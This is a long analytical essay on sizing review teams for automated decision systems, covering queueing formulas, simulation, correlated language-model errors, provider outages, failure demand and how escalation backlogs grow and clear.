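Allowing ten minutes for an answer barely reduces the team needed at the peak, because the team still has only two hours and ten minutes to do the work that arrives in the two busy hours. A longer allowance lets the office spread that work over more time. Once the allowance exceeds about an hour and a half, team size depends on the day's average demand, and the height of the busiest hour no longer matters. These numbers leave out chance and forecast error, so real teams need to be somewhat larger.

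With a constant team of 13, the queue grows from the third hour and reaches about 70 items at the end of the seventh, two hours after the busiest hour ends. An item that arrives at that point waits a little under an hour. Arrivals then slow, and the team clears the queue before closing time. The office uses 130 reviewer-hours, fewer than the 137 in the hourly table, and everybody works a full day. Staffing the office for its busiest hour would mean paying seven more reviewers to answer items faster than any deadline requires.

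Staffing based on average demand still needs a margin. Suppose the office has exactly 12 reviewers and promises to start every item by the end of the next working day. It would break that promise if more than 720 items were waiting at closing time. Starting from an empty queue, a backlog that large would take an average of about 360 working days to build up if chance were the only source of variation, but about 40 if the arrival rate also varied by 15% from day to day, much like the Monday calls at the Israeli bank. It would build up sooner if busy days came in runs, as they did at the bank, where one day's volume helped to predict the next. But a manager who sees a run developing has a day or more to arrange overtime, which is impossible with a ten-minute target.

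The same reasoning applies to longer periods. An office that promises a next-day answer can average demand over the hours of a day but not over the week, so if its Mondays are busy, it needs enough people for Monday and Tuesday together. Canada's Employment Insurance scheme has a 28-day standard, so it can average over whole weeks, but not over a three-month season of heavy claims. The tianpan.co estimate that peaks reach three to five times the daily average is therefore of little use for staffing unless planners also know how long the peaks last and how soon people need an answer.

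Some offices put both kinds of work in one queue. Suppose the example office promises to respond within ten minutes to people who contact it and by the next working day to escalations. In the busiest hour, inbound contacts have an offered load of 6. If all 13 reviewers are busy but take waiting contacts first, one of them becomes free every 46 seconds on average, and the mean wait for a contact is about a minute and a half. Escalations wait longer, but less than an hour and a half on a day that matches the forecast. The small team can keep both promises if every reviewer can handle both kinds of item.

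This approach fails when delay does harm. A shopper whose card payment has gone to a reviewer cannot wait until tomorrow, even if that would meet the service target. On a social network, more people see a harmful post every hour it stays up. The office should first set its deadline according to the harm that waiting causes, then size the team to meet it.

### Planning by simulation

Formulas become hard to use when reviewers have different skills and items move between queues. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook built to plan the work of its content moderators. Thousands of reviewers working for contractors judged posts that users had reported or software had flagged, and each decision took from a few seconds to many minutes.

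The simulator replays historical jobs one by one. Its inputs for each job include when it arrived, how long a reviewer spent on it, whether it moved to another queue or came back later, and how many people viewed the content over time. It also uses data on when reviewers logged in and out, which jobs each could handle, and the rules for assigning work. Available time was difficult to measure because reviewers were often productive for fewer hours than they were at work. The developers estimated the difference from signs such as periods without mouse or keyboard activity.

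The outputs include the number of open jobs over time, the time each job took from arrival to decision, and utilization. Makhijani and colleagues pay most attention to the highest number of open jobs in each queue because it directly affects whether the company meets its deadlines. Planners can test a change by resampling the historical records to create more jobs or fewer reviewers. They can also add a single block of work, such as 200 hours of extra reviews, and see the effect on the queues.

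One test simulated a plan to move a queue to reviewers in Texas, who had 1,660 hours available. The move would raise their work from 1,601 hours to 1,653, and their utilization from 96.4% to 99.6%. In the simulation, this 3% increase in work raised the average time from arrival to decision sevenfold, from 189 seconds to 1,343 (about 22 minutes).

The queueing formulas would have shown a similar risk. Near full utilization, waits are roughly inversely proportional to spare capacity, and the plan cut spare hours from 59 to 7. Unlike the formulas, the simulator can apply the same test to the actual shifts and skills and show when during the day the queues would be longest. Its accuracy is hard to judge from outside, since the published plots use simulated data and don't show their vertical scales. When planners resample past jobs to represent higher demand, the simulator keeps the timing of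 arrivals and the spread of handle times roughly as they were. A defect could change both, so planners would have to design a defect-driven surge themselves.

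## How a defect makes escalations arrive together

The staffing formulas assume that escalations arrive independently. This is reasonable when each escalation has its own cause, such as a blurred document or an unusual claim, but not when one cause, such as a model defect, affects many cases in the same hour. To simulate that kind of surge, planners have to decide how much a defect would raise escalations.

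Using one model for every case makes shared causes more likely. If 100 clerks split the example office's 2,400 cases an hour evenly, a clerk who misread a rule would mishandle at most 24 cases an hour. A model that misapplies a rule can do so in every case the rule covers, from the moment the faulty version goes live. Clerks can also share an error, such as when their manual has a misprint, but they make most of their mistakes independently.

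### From a fault to a surge

An escalation threshold can turn a small change in risk scores into a large change in workload. If the scores, measured on a suitable scale, follow a normal curve and 2% of cases exceed the threshold, a fault that raises every score by half a standard deviation would triple the escalation rate to 6%. A full standard deviation would raise it to about 15%. In an office that normally escalates 10% of cases, a shift of half a standard deviation would only about double the rate, to 22%. Offices that escalate few cases therefore face the largest surges relative to their usual staff.

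Fixed rules can produce the same result when a fault affects only a few cases. If a faulty rule or data feed sends about 4% of the normally automatic cases to reviewers, the example office's escalation rate also rises from 2% to 6%.

One common cause is a bad release, a faulty new version of the model or the software that runs it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded answers from its Claude language models between August and early September 2025. An office that used Claude could have received worse answers without changing anything in its own system. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the problem at first looked like normal variation in performance.

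An intermittent fault would be hard to spot in a review queue too. The example office gets 48 escalations in a normal hour, with a standard deviation of about 7, so an hour with 55 would not look unusual. If the higher rate lasted a whole day, the total would be 550 instead of 480, which is more than three standard deviations above the normal daily total.

How the system measures confidence determines whether a bad release raises escalations. Suppose the system escalates a case when the model gives different answers on repeated runs. A bug that garbles answers at random will make them differ, so reviewers will see the affected cases. But if a bug makes the model misread every amount in the same way, the model can give the same wrong answer each time, and the case will pass without review.

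Repeated answers from one model share most of their errors even without a bug. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small language models on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities. The errors of two answers from the same model correlated at about 0.91. If n answers have errors with correlation r, their average is only as reliable as the average of this many independent answers:

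effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r]

Thirty answers from one model with a correlation of 0.91 provide about as much information as 1.1 independent answers, so agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right.

A changed input feed can also either raise escalations or let errors through without review. Suppose a tax office that supplies applicants' annual incomes starts sending monthly figures by mistake. A rule that escalates any case in which income has fallen by more than half since last year will then escalate almost every case. Without such a rule, the model will process many applicants as poor and may approve them with high confidence.

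A shift in the population can raise escalations even when the software has no fault. If a factory closes or a new law extends a benefit, the office receives claims unlike those used to build the model, and a larger share may score above the threshold. The number of claims is likely to rise as well, and the two increases multiply. If 50% more claims arrive and the escalation rate doubles, reviewers get three times as many escalations.

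A provider outage affects organisations that run their model on another company's servers. Its effect on the review queue depends on the rule for failed requests. If 4% of requests fail after several attempts and each failure goes to a reviewer, escalations triple. If every request fails, all 2,400 cases an hour go to reviewers, which is enough work for 400 people. An office would have to hold most of those cases until the service returned. If it held all 4,800 cases from a two-hour outage and the software then processed them at once, about 96 escalations would reach the queue together.

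### How a varying rate adds to the variance

In all four examples, the escalation rate p, which is the share of cases that escalate, changes from hour to hour. In the example office, the number of cases per hour, N, stays at 2,400. The escalation rate is 6% during incidents, which take up 2% of hours, and 2% the rest of the time, so its average, p̄, is 2.08%.

To find the variance of hourly escalations, count each case as 1 if it escalates and 0 if it does not. The variance of the total is the sum of the variances of the single cases plus the covariances between them:

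- Each case has a variance of p̄(1 − p̄).
- Once the hour's rate is fixed, cases escalate independently, so two given cases both escalate with probability p². The average of p² over all hours exceeds p̄² by the variance of p. The covariance between any two cases in the same hour is therefore Var(p).
- Each of the N cases has a covariance with the N − 1 others, which gives N(N − 1) covariances to add.

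The result is:

variance of hourly escalations = N p̄(1 − p̄) + N(N − 1) Var(p)

The first term is the independent part, which grows in proportion to volume. The second is the shared part, which grows almost exactly with the square of volume. In the example, Var(p) is 0.04² × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.000031.

| | 2,400 cases an hour | 24,000 cases an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Mean escalations per hour | 50 | 499 |
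| Independent part of the variance | 49 | 489 |
| Shared part of the variance | 181 | 18,063 |
| Standard deviation | 15 | 136 |
| Standard deviation, as a share of the mean | 30% | 27% |
| The same share if all cases were independent | 14% | 4.4% |

If the office handled ten times the volume, the relative standard deviation would fall from 14% to 4.4% with independent cases, but only from 30% to 27% with incidents. No amount of extra volume can bring the figure with incidents below 27%, because that is the relative standard deviation of the escalation rate itself. The savings from square-root staffing depend on pooling to reduce variation, but pooling many cases under one model removes little of it.

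The correlation behind this is only about 0.0015 for any two cases in the same hour, which is Var(p) divided by p̄(1 − p̄). That is too small to notice by comparing individual cases, but the office's 2,400 cases produce more than 5.7 million covariances an hour. By the formula for the effective number, the total varies as if the office had only about 510 independent cases. At 24,000 cases, the effective number is still only about 630. With the same pattern of incidents, the shared part of the variance is larger than the independent part in any office with more than about 650 cases an hour.

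Averaging over time reduces relative variation more than adding volume does. Suppose each four-hour incident falls within a single working day. A normal day brings 480 escalations and an incident day 864, and the relative standard deviation of the daily total is about 17%. The office handles 24,000 cases a day; when the same number arrived in one hour, the relative standard deviation was 27%. Most hours of an incident day are still normal, so an office with a next-day deadline has some room to absorb the surge.

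The standard deviation describes typical variation, so it is a poor guide to the size of an incident. Two standard deviations above the mean is about 80 escalations an hour, but an incident hour brings 144 on average. Even without inbound contacts, those escalations have an offered load of 24, which exceeds the office's 16 reviewers. Almost no hours fall between the two levels. A manager who added a margin of two standard deviations would pay for more capacity than a normal hour needs and still have too little in an incident.

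### When uncertainty outweighs random arrivals

*Capacity Sizing Under Parameter Uncertainty* (Bassamboo, Randhawa and Zeevi, 2010) gives a test for when uncertainty about the arrival rate matters more than the irregular timing of arrivals. In its model, the manager of a call centre chooses the number of agents before knowing the arrival rate. Calls then arrive as a Poisson process at a randomly drawn rate, and callers may hang up. The manager pays for agents, callers' waiting time and lost calls.

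The test compares the coefficient of variation of the arrival rate (its standard deviation divided by its mean) with 1/√(offered load), the relative size of chance variation in the number of busy agents. If the coefficient is much larger, uncertainty about the rate dominates, and a square-root margin adds little.

When the rate is that uncertain, the manager can treat staffing as a newsvendor problem. A newsvendor has to buy papers before knowing how many people will want one, and should stop when the expected profit from one more paper no longer covers its cost. For a call centre, the rule is to choose enough agents that the chance of the load exceeding them equals:

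cost of an agent ÷ cost of the waiting and lost calls if that agent's work goes undone

Bassamboo and colleagues tested the rule with costs that made this ratio one quarter. When the load could be anything from 50 to 100 with equal probability, the rule gave 87 agents. The best number was 89, and using the rule cost 0.2% more than the minimum. When the load was known to be 75, the rule gave 75 agents, which left no margin for irregular arrivals. The best number was 83, and using the rule cost 6.6% more than the minimum. The rule came closer to the minimum cost when the manager knew less about demand, because the load was then rarely close to the number of agents, and irregular arrivals matter most when they are close.

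In their data from a European bank, as at the Israeli banks, the number of calls varied far more than it would under a Poisson process. On Monday mornings in 2004, the coefficient of variation was 26.5%, including seasonal changes, compared with 3.3% for a Poisson process.

By this test, random arrivals matter about as much as incidents in an office the size of the example. Both rates triple in an incident, so the total arrival rate also has a coefficient of variation of 27%. The average offered load, including incidents, is about 12.5, so 1/√(offered load) is 28%. The shared part looked more important in the hourly counts because they smooth out short bursts that a team with ten-minute items still has to handle. At ten times the volume, 1/√(offered load) falls to 9%, and incidents matter much more than random arrivals.

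The newsvendor rule itself fits this office badly, though. The main theorem assumes that the arrival rate is spread smoothly over a range, but the example has only two levels, with loads of 12 and 36, and the rule sets capacity equal to one of them. It gives 36 reviewers if the cost ratio is below 2%, and otherwise 12, which leaves no spare capacity in a normal hour. In a more general version of the theorem, the rule's accuracy depends on how likely the arrival rate is to fall close to the chosen capacity. With 12 reviewers, the load equals capacity 98% of the time.

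The manager would do better to choose which load level to cover and then add a square-root margin for it. With the office's usual β of 1.15, covering a load of 36 takes about 43 reviewers.

### Whether different models fail together

The variance would shrink if different models served different cases and had incidents at different times. Ten systems, each with 2,400 cases an hour and independent incidents, would together have a relative standard deviation of 9.6%, compared with 27% for one model serving all 24,000. Recent measurements suggest that language models from different companies share many weaknesses, so assuming independence is too optimistic for some kinds of incident.

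*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison. It covers 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked wrong options at random. On a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, agreement was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choices.

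Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for those shared features. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although nobody had publicly stated a connection between them. The models compared are now old, and current models may share more errors if agreement has kept rising with accuracy.

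Random choice is a low baseline for shared errors, since some wrong options tempt any reader more than others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) attributes many shared errors to such options. When several models failed a question in that test, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

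Using a second model from a different family may not help either. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found that errors of different models correlated at 0.59, which makes 30 answers from different models worth about 1.65 independent ones. Errors were not distinguishably more alike within a family than across families. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), judges from the Gemma and Qwen families had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes, though that study compared few models.

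In other tests, models' errors overlap less. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on 500 calculation problems and found correlations of 0.38 to 0.65 between pairs of models in which problems they got right. The paper concludes that combining models with different errors could still make a system more reliable.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) offers a simple way to represent such overlap. It gives each model a hidden score for a question, and the score determines whether the model errs:

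score = √r × shared factor + √(1 − r) × the model's own noise

Here r is the correlation between any two models' scores. The shared factor acts much like the hourly escalation rate in the variance formula. Adding models averages out their separate noise but leaves the shared factor unchanged.

All these studies measure whether models fail on the same questions. Staffing planners also need to know whether escalations rise in the same hours, which depends on the cause. If a population shift brings in claims that are difficult for most models, review queues at different firms could grow at the same time even when each firm uses a different model. A bad release at one provider would affect only that provider's customers.

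Shared errors can also hide a problem from reviewers. If an office runs two models on every case and escalates those on which they disagree, a case where both make the same mistake will not escalate. Kim and colleagues found a related effect when they used one model to mark another's answers. The marking model overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their shared errors as correct.

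### When several providers fail at once

Walker (2026) reported in *Widespread AI outage underway* that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down in the United States on the morning of 3 September 2026, and that outages are common but rarely hit all three together.

The disruption to Claude lasted from 13:26 to 16:16 UTC, according to a copy of Anthropic's notices in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that the Grok outage began at 13:30 UTC and lasted three and a half hours. On its status page, OpenAI confirmed elevated errors across ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. Its notices ran from 14:58 to 16:55 UTC, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). Some users also reported trouble with Google's Gemini, but CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude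 and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found no acknowledgement from Google.

The companies gave different explanations. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue and OpenAI blamed a routing error that lasted from 14:43 to 15:17 UTC. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to "impacted compute partners". There was no public confirmation of a common cause when Xinhua published its report the next day.

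The Claude and Grok outages may still have had a common cause. Anthropic had agreed to rent all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by SpaceX, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add on*, and the two services failed within minutes of each other. But Anthropic also uses several other suppliers, and it did not name the infrastructure that failed. If the outages had the same source, a firm that kept Grok as a backup for Claude would have been relying on the same data centre for both.

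The notices for Claude and ChatGPT overlapped for 78 minutes on one morning. This could be a coincidence, but such a long overlap is unlikely if outages are independent. Notebookcheck reports about 8 hours of downtime for one service and 13 for the other over 90 days. Two unrelated services with that much downtime would be down together for an average of about three minutes in that period. This comparison overstates the case for a common cause, because outages tend to last for hours at a time and may be more frequent during working hours, when engineers release changes and demand is high.

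One outage can also cause another if customers switch to a rival and overload it. Mathrubhumi reported no verified evidence that people leaving Claude had brought down ChatGPT. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) reported a similar overlap in June 2024, when ChatGPT, Claude and the search service Perplexity all failed on the same morning. Claude and Perplexity recovered sooner than ChatGPT.

Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, points out that switching models does little for a business when several services fail together. It is unclear how far this applied to automated case handling on 3 September. The disruption to Claude and Grok included the APIs, which other firms' software uses to access the models. But the OpenAI components that Notebookcheck counted as affected all belonged to ChatGPT and Codex, so software that called OpenAI's models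 directly may have kept working.

Shared failures also make it less useful to send overflow work to an outside firm. Suppose the firm serves ten offices like the one in the example, each of which needs help in 2% of its working hours. If their incidents are independent, three or more offices will need help at once in fewer than one hour in a thousand, so the firm can manage with enough reviewers for two. If the incidents instead come from a model that all ten offices share, the offices will all need help in the same 2% of hours, and the firm will need enough reviewers for all ten.

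## How the same defect raises inbound contacts

When an automated system makes a wrong decision with high confidence, no reviewer sees the case unless the person affected gets in touch. That person has to notice the problem, decide to object, find a way to reach the organisation and get through to someone who can correct the decision.

How soon people notice an error depends on what kind it is. If a bank wrongly blocks a card, the shopper finds out at the till. A claimant learns of a wrongful refusal when the letter arrives. Someone who receives slightly too little may never check the amount, and people who receive too much have little reason to call until the office asks for the money back.

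Whether they then object depends partly on how much effort it takes. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) divides that effort into three established categories: the learning costs of working out the rules, the compliance costs of filling in forms and finding documents, and the psychological costs of dealing repeatedly with a bureaucracy. Demand often rises when these costs fall. For example, Boston received 33% more reports after it introduced an app for requesting city services.

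A broken channel can delay contacts and bunch them together. When the Pensions Ombudsman's online form was unavailable for part of 2023, complaints fell, then arrived in a rush when the form returned, according to *Generative complaints*, a post based on freedom-of-information requests to a dozen British complaints bodies.

Many people who try to make contact never reach a member of staff. The National Audit Office's *Customer service* (2024) reports that HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, received calls at a rate of 36.5 million a year in 2023–24, but its advisers answered only 16.3 million. Most of the other callers gave up in the queue, or heard a busy message or one directing them to another service.

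Some of those people contact another organisation, so a defect can fill a queue that the organisation responsible for it does not manage. Walley, Found and Williams (2019), in *Failure demand*, studied patients who could not see a family doctor in Britain's National Health Service. Many rang its 111 advice line, and in about half of all calls the adviser recommended seeing a family doctor or another primary care service, which the caller had probably been unable to do. In the example office, by contrast, every contact reaches the same 16 reviewers who handle escalations.

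The chance that a wrong decision leads to a contact is the product of the chances at each step. If 80% of people notice an error, 60% of those decide to object, and 70% of those get through, about a third of wrong decisions will lead to a contact.

### Failure demand

The management writer John Seddon coined the term failure demand for demand caused by "a failure to do something or do something right for the customer". Value demand is demand for the work an organisation exists to do. A tenant's first call to ask the council for a plumber is value demand, while a second call to ask when the plumber is coming is failure demand.

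Published estimates of its size vary widely, partly because their definitions differ. *Rethinking Lean Service* (Seddon, O'Donovan and Zokaei, 2009) puts it at 20 to 60% of customer demand in financial services, and often higher in police forces and local authorities, but does not explain how these shares were measured. Seddon has also claimed that as much as 80 to 90% of demand on police forces and local authorities is avoidable.

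A study with a stated method found much less. Morris and Walley (2021), in *Implementing failure demand reduction as part of a demand management strategy*, examined 534 non-urgent incidents that Gloucestershire police handled in the first two weeks of February 2017. Twelve officers listened to the calls, read the logs and counted repeated or avoidable work. They found such work in 168 incidents (32%), and it made up 30% of all actions. The count included officers' wasted efforts, such as visits when the caller was out, so the share of inbound contacts caused by failure could be higher or lower. In later sampling of other calls to the control room's non-emergency lines, 19.5% came from people trying to reach an officer or get an update.

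HMRC estimates that failure demand caused 72% of its calls in 2023–24, up from 65% in 2018–19. Its definition is very broad and, as the National Audit Office explains, includes customers' own errors that lead to a penalty and calls from people chasing progress before HMRC has missed its deadline. HMRC knows that at least 13% of calls are from people chasing progress, but it has no figures for the other categories. The rise does not show that HMRC is making more mistakes, because as people settle simple questions online, failure demand becomes a larger share of the remaining calls even if its volume stays the same.

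All these figures are averages, but planning for peaks requires knowing how far failure demand jumps when something goes wrong. A short sample can miss such a jump. The example office has an incident about once in 20 working days, so a sample of ten working days has about a 60% chance of containing none.

Continuous measurement would catch more incidents, but it is difficult to sustain. From October 2008 to March 2010, the British government required local authorities to record "avoidable contact", its version of failure demand. The main public reasons for dropping the requirement were the difficulty and cost of collecting the data. Walley and colleagues add that some council staff were reluctant to report the measure accurately. Seddon recommends occasional snapshots because managers tend to turn a continuous measure into a target. Snapshots may be enough to find badly designed processes,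 but an office needs daily counts to detect a defect.

### How a defect divides its errors

A single error can produce an escalation instead of an inbound contact. If the system escalates the case and the reviewer decides it correctly and promptly, the person has no reason to complain. Escalations and contacts rise together only when a defect affects many cases and the escalation threshold catches only some of them.

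Suppose a defect would cause wrong decisions in 240 cases an hour that the system normally gets right. If the system escalates 40% of them, reviewers receive 96 extra escalations an hour. The other 144 people get a wrong decision, and if a third of them make contact, the office receives 48 extra contacts. Both streams triple, as in the example incident. The next table changes only the share of affected cases that the system escalates.

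| Affected cases escalated | Escalations an hour | Wrong decisions issued an hour | Contacts an hour | Offered load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 240 | 104 | 25 |
| 40% | 144 | 144 | 72 | 36 |
| All | 288 | 0 | 24 | 52 |

Reviewers have the least work when the system catches none of the errors, because two thirds of the people harmed by them never get in touch. A manager who judged the system by staff workload would therefore prefer the defect that does the most harm. The difference in workload would disappear if each contact took 30 minutes to handle, because the 80 extra contacts in the first row would then be as much work as the 240 extra escalations in the last.

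This provides a way to test whether a defect raises escalations and inbound contacts together. The result depends on how the defect affects the model's confidence and how quickly people notice the model's errors.

| Effect of the defect | Escalations | Inbound contacts |
|---|---|---|
| The model becomes less confident | Rise at once | Rise later, if people have to wait |
| The system wrongly refuses or blocks people with high confidence | Stay about the same | Rise within minutes or days, followed by appeals |
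| The system makes confident errors that are hard to notice | Stay about the same or fall | Rise days or months later, or never |
| The model becomes less confident in some cases and makes confident errors in others | Rise at once | Rise when people notice |

In the first row, reviewers may correct every error, and contacts rise only because the queue gets longer. HMRC's records suggest that delay can raise contacts. HMRC received 91,217 new complaints in 2022–23, and problems with timeliness accounted for all of that year's increase. People who are still waiting may also call again.

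Only the last row closely matches the claim, and even then escalations and contacts surge together only if people learn of the error quickly. A card issuer could see both surges within the hour. A benefits office that sends its decisions by post would see escalations first and contacts some days later.

The middle rows show why a low escalation rate is poor evidence that the model is working properly. A fault can even reduce escalations. In the earlier example, raising every risk score by half a standard deviation tripled escalations. Lowering every score by the same amount would cut the escalation rate from 2% to about 0.5%, or from 48 cases an hour to 13. The system would then decide 35 cases an hour that it used to send to reviewers. A manager might mistake the drop for an improvement until complaints arrived. Random audits could reveal the problem sooner if the office checked enough cases.

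### When the contacts arrive

A delay can hide a surge of contacts or make it sharper. In the example, a four-hour incident causes 192 extra contacts. If they arrive evenly over the next five working days, the office receives fewer than four extra an hour, too few to stand out from normal variation. The daily total would rise from 240 to 278, and the increase would be unmistakable only in the weekly total.

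If the office posts all the affected letters together and most people read them the next morning, the contacts could arrive within two hours. The rate would then be 120 an hour, five times the usual rate, even though the defect had lasted twice as long.

Contacts from one defect can also come in several waves. In the earlier example of monthly incomes read as annual ones, the people wrongly approved would have little reason to call until the office discovered the error and sent repayment demands. The office can spread those demands over several weeks.

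### The two streams added together

When two streams share a cause, their combined variance is larger than the sum of their separate variances:

variance of total = variance of escalations + variance of contacts + 2 × covariance

The covariance measures how much the two streams move together. In the example, an incident adds 96 escalations and 48 contacts an hour, and 2% of hours fall during incidents. If the streams are otherwise independent, their covariance is 96 × 48 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 90.

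| | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Escalations an hour | 229 | 15 |
| Inbound contacts an hour | 70 | 8 |
| Total, if the streams were independent | 299 | 17 |
| Total, with the covariance counted twice | 480 | 22 |

Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives a correlation of about 0.7. It is below 1 because each stream also varies by chance, independently of the other. Chance matters less over a whole day, so if each incident raises both streams on the same day, the correlation between their daily totals is about 0.9.

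The difference between 17 and 22 items an hour is less than one reviewer's work. The greater danger is that a shared defect makes the two surges coincide more often. If each stream had incidents independently in 2% of hours, both would surge together in 0.04% of hours, or one hour in 2,500. With a shared defect, they surge together in 2% of hours, 50 times as often.

A planner who assumed the two surges were independent might prepare only for the larger one. The total load would then be 28, with 24 from escalations and the normal 4 from contacts. With the office's usual square-root margin, the planner would schedule about 34 reviewers. A joint incident has a load of 36, so this team would fall behind.

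A delay between the streams changes both the correlation and the peak. For the next table, we assume that the surge in contacts also lasts four hours but starts later than the surge in escalations.

| Delay before contacts surge | Correlation in the same hour | Standard deviation of the total | Highest offered load |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 22 | 36 |
| 2 hours | 0.35 | 20 | 36 |
| 4 hours or more | about 0 | 17 | 28 |

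If contacts arrive four or more hours after the escalations, an analyst who compared the two hour by hour would find no connection, even though one defect caused both surges. To find it, the analyst would have to compare escalations in each hour or day with contacts in later ones. The delay lowers the peak, but the office may still have unfinished escalations when the contacts arrive.

### Why separate plans miss the joint surge

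Many organisations handle escalations and inbound contacts in different departments. Seddon and colleagues trace this division to a 1978 article by Richard Chase, who argued that a back office with no customer contact could run as efficiently as a factory. Managers then ask how much work is coming in, how many people they have and how long each task takes. Seddon and colleagues object that this approach treats all demand as work to be done and hides the failures that caused some of it. When a back-office system makes a wrong decision, the call centre counts the resulting call as ordinary demand.

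Separate plans can still provide enough people. In the example, an incident adds a load of 16 in the back office and 8 in the call centre. If each department can bring in enough extra staff for its own surge, the organisation has the 24 it needs, plus some margin.

Problems arise when both departments count on the same people. A shared reserve of 16 would cover either surge alone but would be eight short in a joint incident. Borrowing staff fails for the same reason. Suppose the back office has ten reviewers, the call centre has six, and the back office plans to borrow from the call centre when escalations rise. In a joint incident, the call centre has a load of 12 and nobody to spare. Each department's plan could look sound for years if the department had tested it only against its own surges.

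When the contacts come later than the escalations and departments share their figures, a jump in escalations on Monday may give the call centre a day to prepare for complaints. Confident errors show up first at the call centre, which needs to tell the people who run the model before more wrong decisions go out. Seddon and colleagues say that demand on the service organisations they have studied is largely predictable. That may be true of recurring failures, but records of past demand don't help much to predict when a new defect will appear.

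### When AI makes complaining easier

Anyone can now ask a chatbot to explain an appeal procedure and draft the letter, so the same number of wrong decisions may produce more contacts than before. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 surges in demand on government services in 11 jurisdictions that officials or reputable outside sources had linked to AI. Officials made the link in 58 cases. Some German social courts largely attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims. People there now contest refusals more often, although there is no evidence that their chance of success has improved. The collection cannot show how much of any surge AI caused, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release in 2022.

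American complaint figures show how hard it is to separate AI's effect on complaint volumes from other causes. American Banker's *CFPB complaints skyrocket amid efforts to defund, cut staff* reports that complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rose from 1.66 million in 2023 to 3.19 million in 2024. *Generative complaints* cites a US study that found signs of AI-written text in 18% of complaints to the bureau. Even if that share applied to 2024, and none of those complaints would have been made without AI, they would account for little more than a third of the increase.

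AI can also make each complaint longer. Schmitz and colleagues judged that submissions had become more complex in 90% of their cases, and some letters to the German courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. If half the people with a wrong decision in the example incident made contact, instead of a third, contacts would rise to 96 an hour and the offered load would rise from 36 to 40. If each contact also took 15 minutes instead of ten, the load would reach 48.

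## How a backlog grows and clears

During an incident, 216 items an hour reach the example office, but its 16 reviewers can finish only 96. The other 120 join the backlog, and after four hours about 480 items are waiting. Arrivals then fall back to 72 an hour. The reviewers must handle those too, which leaves time for only 24 old items an hour. Clearing the backlog therefore takes 20 working hours and delays answers for another two days.

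One equation covers both phases:

change in backlog per hour = arrivals per hour − capacity per hour

Capacity is the number of items the team finishes in an hour when everyone is busy. During an incident, the backlog grows by the difference between arrivals and capacity. After the incident, it shrinks only by the spare capacity, here 24 items an hour. The figures exclude the dozen or so items already on desks when the incident begins.

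If an incident lasts D hours and multiplies normal arrivals by m, the clearing time is:

clearing time = D × (mρ − 1)/(1 − ρ)

Here ρ is the normal utilization, so the example gives 4 × 1.25/0.25 = 20 hours. The next table shows the same incident with different numbers of reviewers.

| Reviewers | Normal utilization | Backlog after four hours | Spare capacity afterwards | Time to clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
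| 13 | 92% | 552 | 6 an hour | 92 hours |
| 14 | 86% | 528 | 12 an hour | 44 hours |
| 16 | 75% | 480 | 24 an hour | 20 hours |
| 20 | 60% | 384 | 48 an hour | 8 hours |
| 24 | 50% | 288 | 72 an hour | 4 hours |

Cutting the team from 16 reviewers to 14 makes the backlog only 10% larger but more than doubles the time needed to clear it, because it halves the spare capacity. On a normal day, 14 reviewers start 93% of items within ten minutes, so the manager would not notice this weakness until an incident.

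These clearing times are averages. Because arrivals and handle times vary, actual clearing times have a standard deviation of two or three hours with 16 reviewers and about 20 hours with 13. A slower recovery also makes it more likely that another incident will start before the first backlog clears. If incidents start at random, about once every 200 working hours, that probability is 10% with 16 reviewers and 37% with 13.

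Most of the people who wait have nothing to do with the original fault. Of the 2,304 items that pass through the queue before it empties, 1,440 arrive after the incident is over. If reviewers take items in order, one that arrives just as the incident ends waits five hours. The average wait is two and a half hours, and about 97% miss the ten-minute target. Even so, the office would start about 85% of its items on time over the 200 working hours between incidents and could report that it had met its 80% target.

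### Repeat contacts from people still waiting

Some people who have heard nothing will get in touch again. Suppose that each waiting item prompts a repeat contact with a fixed probability per working hour, the repeat rate, and that the office treats every repeat as a new item needing ten minutes of work. The equation becomes:

change in backlog per hour = new arrivals + repeat rate × backlog − capacity

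At a repeat rate of 2% an hour, the backlog reaches about 500 items by the end of the incident. A backlog of that size leads to ten repeats an hour, which use up ten of the 24 items of hourly spare capacity. The backlog shrinks slowly at first, then faster as fewer people are left waiting, and clears about 27 hours after the incident ends.

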